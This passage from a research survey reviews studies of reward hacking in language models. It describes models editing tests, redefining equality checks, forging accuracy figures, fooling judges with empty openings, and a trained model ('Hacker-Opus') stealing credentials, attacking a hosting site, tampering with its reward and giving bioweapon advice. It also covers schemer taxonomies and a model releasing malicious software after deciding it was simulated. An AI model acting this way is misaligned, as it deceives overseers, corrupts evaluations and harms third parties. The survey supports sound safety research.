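A model can also learn an exploit without making reward a goal. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained four Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on simple grid games, each with a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. In one game, a boat earned reward for crossing arrows on a circular track, and the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest models earned a reward of about 22, while their hidden score, which measured progress around the track, ended near zero. None of the models showed such a gap before training.

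Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure to explore. The models found the back-and-forth trick almost immediately and never sampled a full lap, so training could not reinforce one. In another game, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the result, and finer credit assignment did not help either.

Another reason may be that the visible reward barely distinguished the two strategies. A much larger model that completed laps without this training earned only about 24. When two strategies score almost equally well, training tends to favour whichever was more common at the start. These results can be explained without assuming that the models represent a grader, and Çağatan and Zhao leave testing for transfer to coding agents to later work.

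### Cheating that spreads without training

Models can also carry cheating from one task to another without any change to their weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had also been empty.

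Most agents copied the cheat in the record even when it was labelled as rejected. A model concerned only with its score would have good reason to copy an accepted cheat, but little reason to copy a rejected one. The agents may have taken any example as a guide to how people work in that setting, or simply imitated what was in the prompt. Either way, a single example in the prompt can make cheating spread in the way that researchers attribute to changed weights in training experiments. Researchers therefore need to test a trained model in fresh contexts that contain no cheating before concluding that training gave it a new aim.

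### Eighty flawed environments

The best evidence that a model can learn to aim at scoring well comes from Anthropic. In August 2026, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and Hubinger published *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, in which they trained a model the size of Claude Opus with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 production environments they knew to be exploitable. They meant the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, as a plausible example of what a real training run might produce if a developer made little effort to prevent hacking.

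The researchers then simulated several recent security incidents. In one, in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. In a simulation of that incident, Hacker-Opus stole credentials, moved through the computer cluster it was running on, and tried to get the answer key from Hugging Face and to hijack the grader. In another simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered an attack and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus confirmed that the target appeared to be real, then went ahead with the attack. The checkpoint it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack.

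Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. In its chain of thought, it expressed a strong wish to satisfy the grader or get a high score. Tricks learned on coding tasks would not produce such varied behaviour, so something more general must have transferred.

The model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or where misbehaving would not have raised its score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode. A generally malicious model should have misbehaved in some of those tests, as MacDiarmid's model did. These results are what one would expect from a model that will do almost anything for its score on the current task but has otherwise kept the behaviour it started with.

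However, Qi and colleagues warn that ordinary alignment tests would have revealed little of what was wrong with Hacker-Opus. As with the released o3, it could have behaved well in those tests because of sound values or because of the same concern with scores that drove its attacks.

### Why did one model turn on its developers and the other not?

The o3 checkpoints sided more with their grader as training went on, but OpenAI found no malicious persona. This gives only limited support to the idea that the model learned to aim for a high score rather than changing character, because successful reward hacking was very rare in that stretch of training. The result shows that a model can become more concerned with its grader without much cheating and without becoming malicious, but it leaves open whether a lot of rewarded cheating would have produced a malicious persona.

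Hacker-Opus is a better comparison because it cheated a great deal but showed no general malice. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their 2025 model a few exploits, through documents or prompts that presented them as hacks, and the model then used them. That may have encouraged it to see itself as a misbehaving AI. Hacker-Opus instead trained on a wide range of flawed environments, where looking for whatever each grader would accept was more useful than any one exploit. The models also differed in size, starting point and amount of training, and no published experiment has varied these one at a time.

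More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. The same finetuning led GPT-4.1 both to choose lenient graders and to talk about dictatorship, and a model with a general aim of scoring well may still perform a familiar exploit out of habit. How much each explanation contributes differs between models. Narrow habits account for most of what the Olmo models and the small grid-game models did, while Hacker-Opus's behavior is hard to explain without an aim that carried over from one grader to the next.

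## Does it matter whether the grader is a program or a learned model?

Hacker-Opus looked for whatever each grader would accept, which depends on how the grader produces a score. Satisfying a program requires knowledge of what it checks, while satisfying a learned grader, such as a network trained on people's preferences or a language model acting as judge, requires something closer to knowledge of taste.

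### One function, three graders

Suppose the model writes a date function that handles ordinary leap years but not the exception for century years, so it wrongly accepts 29 February 1900.

A verifier scores this function 1 or 0 by a fixed rule. In mathematics, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer, as *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes. For a formal proof, it checks that every step follows, and for code, it runs tests. The flawed date function fails if a hidden test uses a year like 1900 and passes otherwise. A model that predicted this grader would therefore predict test inputs and expected outputs, and could ignore comments and tidy variable names because they don't affect the score.

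Developers use a learned reward model when no program can check what they want, such as whether an answer is helpful. This is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training fits the scores to their choices. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper on preference training, sets out the standard method. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$:

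$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The loss is the negative log-probability of the choices people made:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\left(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\right)$$

If raters compare a flawed function that has clear comments and a friendly explanation with a correct one that has neither, and they don't run the code, perhaps 88% of them choose the flawed one. A grader trained on these comparisons minimizes its loss by scoring the flawed function about 2 points higher, because $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. A model that predicted this grader's scores would be predicting what the raters noticed and liked.

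The third grader is a language model with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the particular prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. If every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Let the rubric give 4 points for rejecting impossible dates such as 30 February, 4 for handling leap years including century years, and 2 for explaining the code. The flawed function deserves 6 points out of 10. If a comment mentions leap years and the judge accepts that as enough, it gets all 10. A model that predicted this grader would ask which criteria are likely to be on the list and how little evidence the judge needs for each.

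Real training often combines program graders with learned ones. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier work that supplemented a program's checks with a preference reward model or a language model that checks intent. Training this way would encourage a model to learn about both kinds of grader.

### Programs and hidden tests

A program either accepts a particular wrong output or rejects it, and anyone with the code can investigate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, points out that flattery can influence a learned scorer but not a program that runs tests. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing verifiers before training, which means feeding them many strange outputs to see which ones they wrongly accept. One fault it describes is a verifier that runs only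 the visible tests.

Developers can still miss such faults, which don't show up in the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of a training run doesn't help detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted. To find those answers, someone has to check a sample independently.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies an easily overlooked fault in verifiers. In its puzzles, a model gets descriptions of a set of trains, learns which ones go east, and must give a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". A verifier that checks only whether the rule sorts these trains correctly will also accept a list of the eastbound ones. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and tested the same answer again. A general rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails.

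GPT-5 models and Olmo 3 sometimes submitted lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. Shortcuts became more common as the puzzles got harder. With GPT-5-mini, they also increased with reasoning effort, from none at the low setting to 32 at medium and 84 at high. These models differ in many ways besides their training, so Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model, changing only the verifier. The copy trained with the flawed verifier learned the shortcut, and the one whose verifier renamed the trains did not.

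That experiment shows that a model can learn a shortcut from a flawed verifier. It doesn't show that the model represented the verifier, since listing the trains could be a habit. Olmo 3, which took these shortcuts, is also the model in which vigji found no growth in reward-seeking. GPT-5 sometimes hid its list inside something that looked like a rule, which more strongly suggests that it represented a verifier. A verifier that checks only the labels gives no extra credit for the disguise, so GPT-5 may have been writing for a stricter reader, or trying to match the format the task asked for.

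### When the tests contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a real benchmark with tests much like the date test that requires 30 February. It took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. The "one-off" version changed one expected output, for instance from 4 to 5. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added a second one that required a different answer. The agents could see the tests but were told to follow the specification, so any pass counted as cheating.

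GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks built from SWE-bench, a set of bug fixes in large codebases. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks built from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test's input, counted how many times the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

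GPT-5 is more than a year old, and Gray Swan's current figures show that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra seldom cheats on Gray Swan's tasks. The effect of the prompt's wording is of more lasting interest. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt, but 1% of the time with a strict prompt that told it to stop and report faulty tests and not to shape its code around them. With the same strict prompt, o3 cheated 33% of the time.

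The loosest prompt also asked the model to pass all the tests, so a model that obeyed it could have been trying to please the user. The SWE-bench results are harder to explain that way, because they came from a strict prompt. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for human attention and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%. A model that aimed to pass the tests by any means should have kept cheating, so much of GPT-5's cheating seems to have depended on having no other way to finish.

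Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered performance on the original tasks. A model can still try to guess the hidden tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives an example. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had to train and evaluate a small machine learning model in several steps, read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

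All of Thaman's tasks can be solved honestly, so they measure whether agents take unnecessary shortcuts. Across 13 models, the rate of shortcut-taking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but relied mainly on supervised training afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. This comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

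In longer chains of tasks, agents took shortcuts much more often at the fifth step, the first where the grader used data they couldn't see. Before that, they could check their own work. Thaman suggests that agents are more likely to take shortcuts when they can't check their work, which would also explain why a model starts thinking about hidden tests.

When Thaman restricted file access, tightened the checks on outputs and required proof that each step had happened, shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, and the success rate barely changed. Developers can make repairs like these because a program's faults are definite, but the drop in shortcuts doesn't show whether the agents had become any less inclined to look for faults.

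### Too much of a learned reward

A reward model scores every possible answer, with errors of varying size that can't be fixed by correcting one line of code. The OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before reasoning models existed. Human scores are expensive to collect, so they treated one large reward model's scores as the true ones. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

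At first the gold score rose along with the proxy's score. Then it peaked and fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. To describe the curve, they measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between its new and old probabilities. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

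The first formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the first curve peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gain of 1.25, which corresponds to keeping the highest-scoring of about 1,400 answers. Drawing more answers than that would make the true result worse.

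Random error in the proxy can't explain that decline. If the proxy's score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true score. This is always positive, so noise alone would slow the gain without reversing it. Since the gold score did fall, the optimised models must have been reaching answers that the proxy overrated for some other reason.

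Gao and colleagues found that more preference data and larger reward models gave better gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping training earlier, and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of overoptimization curve in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. No grader scores the model's outputs during training in these methods, so the curve alone is poor evidence that a model pursues a high score from its grader.

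Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most roughly

$$\sigma_R \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is how far training may move the language model in KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, moving the model further can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More comparisons raise the limit very slowly. Doubling a limit set by 1,000 relevant comparisons would take about a trillion, because the logarithm has to quadruple. The formula's shape closely fitted the paper's experiments,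 which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of preferences. Developers therefore can't expect to remove a reward model's exploitable errors just by collecting more comparisons.

### Judges that accept a colon

A language model acting as judge can make much cruder mistakes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one discovered when a training run collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and wrote only a short opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge compared each response with a reference answer, yet kept marking these openings as correct.

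They then tried ten such empty responses on a range of judges. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the collapsed run, marked "Thought process:" as correct 67% of the time. GPT-4o did so 29% of the time, OpenAI's o1 3.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.5%. Even a single colon sometimes worked. Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training new judges on 20,000 additional examples of bare opening sentences labelled as wrong.

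A learned grader can accept a colon as the answer to a physics question, which no human marker would do. Its errors therefore don't always resemble human taste, and a model that knew only about people would have little reason to predict this error. The model could still accidentally produce an opening with no answer after it, and training could reinforce that output even if the model had no concept of a grader.

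Rubric judges make errors that are easier to anticipate. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge, and checked the results with three stronger judges. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria the model had just begun to earn credit for. The share of this new credit rejected by all three stronger judges rose over training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

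In about a third of the errors, the judge gave credit for a requirement with several parts when the response met only some of them, as with the century years in the date rubric. In others, it gave credit for claims the response never stated, or for text on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the better one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same.

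Even training with the better judge didn't improve the responses overall. Strong judges comparing responses without a rubric rated the original model's above the trained model's. Training had made the responses more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. A rubric that rewards mentioning things favors responses that mention more of them, and a more accurate judge can't correct for qualities that the rubric leaves out.

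### Flattery at scale

The best-known failure of this kind occurred in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

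Before the release, OpenAI's usual tests of behaviour had looked good, and people in a small trial had liked the new model. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the trial results. Like the thumbs ratings, the trial measured what people liked, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too agreeable. A developer can check a faulty unit test against the specification, but checking a reward based on approval against more approval ratings may repeat the error.

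OpenAI's account contains no evidence that GPT-4o thought about its raters. Training could have made agreeable replies more common, as it does with any behavior that scores well. The update also combined several changes, so it is unclear how much the new signal contributed.

### A model that learned its grader's tastes

An Anthropic experiment provides an example of a model deliberately pursuing high scores from a reward model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 biases and trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing them as flaws in real reward models. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first with example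 responses and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model. They never rewarded it for exploiting the other five.

During this training, the model also exploited the five held-out biases much more often. One was a supposed tendency of reward models to give higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model showed far less of this behaviour when the researchers ran the same training without the documents. The behaviour therefore depended on both the information about reward models in the documents and the training that taught the model to use it.

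A second test introduced new biases in the prompt. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour needless code blocks, and then answered a question about a different article. After training, the model adopted such biases more often when an article attributed them to reward models than when it attributed them to other groups, such as mathematicians. Before training, the attribution made almost no difference. Højmark and colleagues' definition requires this kind of causal evidence.

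The 47 biases have little in common except that reward models are said to have them. No single habit covers both chocolate in recipes and medical advice, so doing whatever reward models rate highly was probably the easiest general rule to learn. That fits the diversity hypothesis. But ordinary training includes neither a written list of the grader's flaws nor thousands of examples of exploiting them, so the experiment shows that a model can acquire this aim, but not how often ordinary training would produce it.

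The researchers also trained the model to conceal what it was doing. Three teams with access to its weights and training data still discovered its aim, but a fourth team that could only talk to it did not.

### Changing only the grader

Few experiments train the same model on the same tasks with different kinds of grader. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) did so for mathematics, using GPT-4o as an independent check. When the grader was a language model finetuned to verify answers, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's assessment, a sign of reward hacking. Training stayed stable with a rule-based verifier and with a language model that hadn't been finetuned for verification.

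In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. A program calculated which features of the request had determined the decision, so they could measure the true reward exactly. They trained the model against this exact grader and, separately, against flawed ones. The true score started at 0.73.

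| Grader during training | Score from that grader | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Program that checks only the decision | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Program that checks whether the cited reasons are sufficient | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Program that rewards real reasons and ignores extra ones | 0.97 | 0.69 |

The last two graders gave full credit to explanations that cited everything relevant plus a lot that wasn't, so the model learned to pad. Both graders were programs, though one might expect padding from a model trying to impress a judge. The grader that checked only the decision soon gave every attempt the same score, which left the model almost nothing to learn from. Replacing part of the exact grader with a language model did no harm, because the grader still ranked explanations in nearly the right order.

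In this setting, whether the grader was a program or a learned model mattered much less than whether it overrated something the model being trained could easily do. The experiment used a small model and one narrow kind of task. The two main patterns recurred in repeat runs, but the amount of damage varied.

The result also helps with a disagreement described in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026). One view is that reinforcement learning tolerates verifier errors and any hacking comes from the base model. The other is that training amplifies hacking. Arunkumar and colleagues found that random errors weakened learning, while consistent overrating taught the model a hack. This also fits a model that predicts its grader, since it can learn to anticipate consistent errors but not random ones.

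Neither comparison tested whether the models came to represent their graders. Anthropic found that silent grader awareness was concentrated in environments where another model did the grading. This finding is more relevant to the question, but those environments also differed from the others in other ways.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why we can predict little about how a grader's errors will affect training just by counting them. They study a simplified model with one prompt and a fixed set of possible outputs. In the simplest case, where the outputs share no features, training follows the same softmax equation as the earlier model of competing strategies, in which the push towards an output equals its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

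A grader's error is harmful if it gives a bad output a high reward and training makes that output more likely. The error is usually benign if the mistaken reward is still below the model's average reward at the start of training, because the output will tend to become less likely. It is also benign if the model almost never produces the output.

A grader's error can even help training. Suppose the model writes a fully correct date function 1% of the time, a version that ignores century years 30% of the time, and useless code otherwise. If the grader gives the middling version 0.8, the average reward starts at 0.25. The push towards each version is its frequency times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That is 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165 for the middling version and 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075 for the correct one, so the push towards the middling version is 22 times as strong. If the grader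 instead gives the middling version 0, the average falls to 0.01 and only the correct function gains. The model then learns the correct function sooner, even though the grader underrates a nearly correct answer. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around middling outputs for an arbitrarily long time, and show that partial credit can cause this problem in real language models.

All-or-nothing tests by default make the helpful error of giving no credit to partly correct answers, while reward models and rubrics tend to give partial credit. The harmful errors of reward models and rubrics, such as favoring a certain tone or length, also tend to be easy to trigger, since every answer already has a tone and a length. A program's worst errors, such as accepting an edited test file, often occur only when the model being trained does something it rarely does.

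However, the guarantee that rare outputs are harmless weakens as training gets longer. It also depends on how rare an output is at the start, and a model that predicts its grader may find the exploit much sooner than one that stumbles on it. Thinking about graders could therefore turn benign errors into harmful ones. Shang and colleagues don't consider this possibility, but it follows from how their result depends on probability.

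### Tests are rare, but readers are everywhere

The kind of grader might also affect where a learned aim shows up outside training, though so far this is an argument with little direct evidence. A model that had learned to pass hidden tests would find none in most conversations, such as when someone asks for advice about a difficult relative, and might simply be helpful. But every reply has a reader, so a model that had learned to satisfy a judge would always have someone similar to satisfy. It might flatter that reader or sound more certain than it should.

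On this view, a model that tries to satisfy a program misbehaves seriously in a few settings, for example by forging results or altering tests, while a model that tries to satisfy a learned grader misbehaves more mildly but in nearly every setting. Anthropic's steering experiment fits the claim about learned graders, since suppressing the model's grader awareness mainly changed how it presented its work.

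One objection is that a model may learn a broader aim than passing tests, such as satisfying whatever checks its output. The o3 checkpoints imagined graders in scenarios that had no test suite, and Hacker-Opus gave dangerous biological advice when it expected a grader to reward that advice. A model with this broader aim could treat a reader as another grader, even if only programs had graded it in training.

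The argument also depends on a model treating readers and judges alike. The model that Marks and colleagues trained distinguished between them at least partly, since it adopted new biases more readily when they belonged to reward models than when they belonged to people. Yet in ordinary chats that didn't mention a reward model, it also exploited the biases it had already learned, even though the chocolate would only have puzzled a person. Those chats resembled its training prompts, so they can't show whether it would have done the same in conversations unlike its training.

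## What exactly is a model pursuing when it tries to satisfy a grader?

Suppose the tests for a date function wrongly require it to accept 30 February, and the model writes code that does. The model might believe that the user wants whatever passes the tests. It might want the tests to pass, or want a high reward by any means. It might want to avoid being changed by training. Or it might have no aim, and write this code only because similar code has scored well before. All of these would produce the same function, and would lead to different behaviour only in other situations, such as when the model can edit the tests or thinks nobody will run them.

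### Playing the training game

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a training-gamer if it understands the process that trains it and aims for reward on the current episode. An episode is the set of actions that share one reward. A terminal training-gamer values this reward, or success on some other part of the grading process, for its own sake, while an instrumental training-gamer wants it as a means to something else. Carlsmith calls an instrumental training-gamer a schemer if it wants reward in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. For example, a schemer might score well so that training doesn't change its long-term goal.

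Models can also do well in training without gaming it, by pursuing either the goal that developers specified or another goal that happens to produce the same behaviour. None of these models is automatically safe. *Why focus on schemers in particular*, part of the same report, points out that developers may specify the wrong goal and that a model that values reward may try to seize control of the process that assigns it, though Carlsmith still considers schemers the scariest.

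### Other things that training might favour

An action earns reward, the reward changes the weights, and the new weights determine how the deployed model behaves. Redwood Research uses "fitness-seeker" for a model that pursues either its own influence on the deployed model's behaviour, which is the end of this causal chain, or something just before it, such as reward on the episode. A schemer pursues a later effect of that influence.

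A fitness-seeker could also care about a single action. When rewards arrive at several points, basic policy gradients reinforce the action at step $t$ in proportion to its return,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. With one reward at the end and no discount, every action has the same return, so a model that cares only about its current action behaves just like one that cares about the episode. The difference matters if the model might try to take over its own grading. One action can hardly accomplish that, but a long episode leaves time to try.

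A single transcript can contain more than one episode. If developers reward a model separately for admitting that it cheated, the admission is its own episode. A model that pursued only the current episode's reward might therefore cheat on the task and then confess sincerely.

GRPO compares rollouts with one another, so it might even favour a model that tries to outscore the other rollouts in its group. In the earlier example, three of eight rollouts passed, and each of the three got an advantage of +1.29. If one of those three made the other two fail, its advantage would rise to +2.65. Redwood Research mentions this kind of sabotage as a possibility.

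An influence-seeker wants to be the version of the model that does the work after deployment, even if this means giving up reward now. Redwood Research finds influence-seeking about as plausible as reward-seeking. It could arise from a schemer that forgets why it wanted to be selected, since it never needs the reason during training.

The table lists the behaviour to expect from a model with only one motive:

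| What the model pursues | If no grader is present | If the grader is wrong | If the model can alter the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task as specified | Does the task | Does the task and accepts a low score | Leaves the grader alone |
| The grader's approval | Imagines a grader or follows other motives | Gives the grader what it accepts | Persuades or deceives it |
| Reward in this episode | Acts as if graded or follows other motives | Takes the higher score | Overwrites the reward, even if developers will find out |
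| Being the behaviour that training selects | Does whatever keeps it in use | Takes the higher score unless this risks removal | Tampers only if it expects to survive |
| A further goal that high reward protects | Works towards the goal if this seems safe | Takes the higher score if this protects the goal | Tampers only if this serves the goal |

Approval and reward are easy to confuse. Suppose a model finds a bug that lets it overwrite the number used in its weight update, while the tests still fail and the logged score stays low. A model whose goal is to increase that number would use the bug, but it wouldn't help a model whose goal is to pass the tests or impress a judge.

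Predictions about what a model will do without a grader are the least certain, because they depend on how it treats the possibility that it is in training. Suppose a model gains 1 from padding an answer if a grader reads it, but loses 0.2 either way because it also cares about the user's time. If it weighs the odds, it will pad only when it thinks the chance of a grader is above 20%. But it might always act as though it were in training, and pad regardless of the evidence. Redwood Research points out that training could favour this, since a model that weighs the odds will try less hard to satisfy the grader whenever it mistakes training for real use. This pressure may be weak, though, if the model is never as confident during training that it is in real use as it later becomes when it actually is.

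Hacker-Opus, which Anthropic trained on exploitable environments, is the closest known match to a model that pursues reward in the current episode. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quoted in the comments on *RL creates split personas* (Betley, 2026), describes it as reasonably close to Carlsmith's terminal training-gamer. When Anthropic used Hacker-Opus to monitor for reward hacking, it didn't cover for copies of itself. This fits a model that pursues only its own reward, since that reward doesn't depend on what happens to the copy, but a model that simply did the monitoring task would behave the same way. Hacker-Opus also seemed unaware of its tendency to hack, though a schemer would deny that tendency too.

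### Four readings of one sentence

A model's motive remains unclear even when its chain of thought mentions reward. Turner gives four readings of a sentence such as "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be copying the way AIs talk in its pretraining text. It may want reward as a means to something else, or it may value reward for its own sake. Turner's 2022 essay argued against only the last of these readings.

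Suppose X is accepting 30 February as a valid date. A model that uses the word loosely should reject the date once someone explains that the tests are wrong. If the sentence comes from a stereotype about AI, a model that had never read about AI should write it less often. But a model that values reward for its own sake and one that seeks it for some other purpose will write the same sentence and code until reward stops serving that purpose.

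### Planning for reward and changing the grader

Knowing that a model values reward doesn't tell us whether it plans ahead or whether it treats the grading process as something it can change. A commenter on *Physics of RL* separated these two questions. A model could predict which tests will run and write code to pass them without considering whether it could edit the tests. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit interferes with its grading without planning to.

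In an online discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, one contributor argued that a smart enough planner trained by reinforcement learning will pursue reward, but that whether it would wirehead, or seize control of its own reward signal, is a further question. On this view, unless the system cared mostly about immediate reward, it would have to plan carefully to keep the reward coming after taking control, and its other motives could influence that plan. Another participant thought guarding against tampering was more important, because a model that optimises reward needs a much more secure reward function.

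The strongest evidence on o3 is about a grader that the model treats as fixed, whereas Hacker-Opus was also willing to change its own reward function.

### Perhaps there is no single aim

All of these candidates assume that a model keeps one aim across situations. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2026 that most undesirable habits people notice in everyday use are closer to reflexes. A model that pursues reward should adapt when it gets new information about what will earn reward, whereas a reflex would stay the same.

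Claude Fable 5 has verbal habits that may once have impressed a judge in training. In nostalgebraist's experience, the model can accurately explain why such a habit doesn't work on a particular user and then repeat it. If the model were trying to satisfy that user, or a judge who could see the user's annoyance, it should have stopped.

Models pursue scores more flexibly in some settings. nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's tests that METR couldn't assign it a meaningful score, yet it hardly ever seemed to cheat in the blogger's own work. The proposed explanation is that models recognise graded episodes, such as benchmark tasks and training exercises, and behave differently in them. In nostalgebraist's informal comparison, a model given a numerical score exploited the score's flaws, while a model given the same criteria as guidance, without a score, produced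 results much closer to what the blogger wanted.

This account relies heavily on one person's experience. Schoen, who co-wrote the metagaming study, replied that other users regularly see reward hacking in ordinary coding work. Another reader suggested that the important difference may be how long a model works without anyone checking in, since training tasks and unattended jobs both run without check-ins. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing short graded tasks with long ungraded ones.

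Byrnes (2026), in *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment*, takes up nostalgebraist's observation and divides graded episodes by type of grader. On this view, a model trained with both verifiers and language-model judges tries to work out which it faces, then ruthlessly pursues the criterion if it is a verifier and tries to trick the grader if it is a judge. Byrnes sets aside whether any deeper motive lies behind this behaviour.

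### Split personas

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many personas during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Betley thinks that extensive reinforcement learning then teaches the model to adopt, in each context, whichever persona is most likely to earn reward there. A persona includes beliefs as well as values, so one of them might believe that its surroundings are simulated.

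Suppose one training environment in ten rewards hacking. The model learns there that hacking is acceptable in general, and also that it is acceptable in environments like that one. Training in the other nine counteracts the general lesson but leaves much of the narrower one in place, because those environments look different. If so, alignment training in other environments might never make a model reliably aligned while developers keep rewarding misbehaviour in some.

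Betley's main example is an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a security test. The model reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that had issued the security certificates. Training may have encouraged that conclusion. If a model never loses reward for attacking real systems, it can only lose reward by deciding that a system is real and stopping. Betley predicts that such a model would still judge sensibly whether its surroundings were real if someone simply asked.

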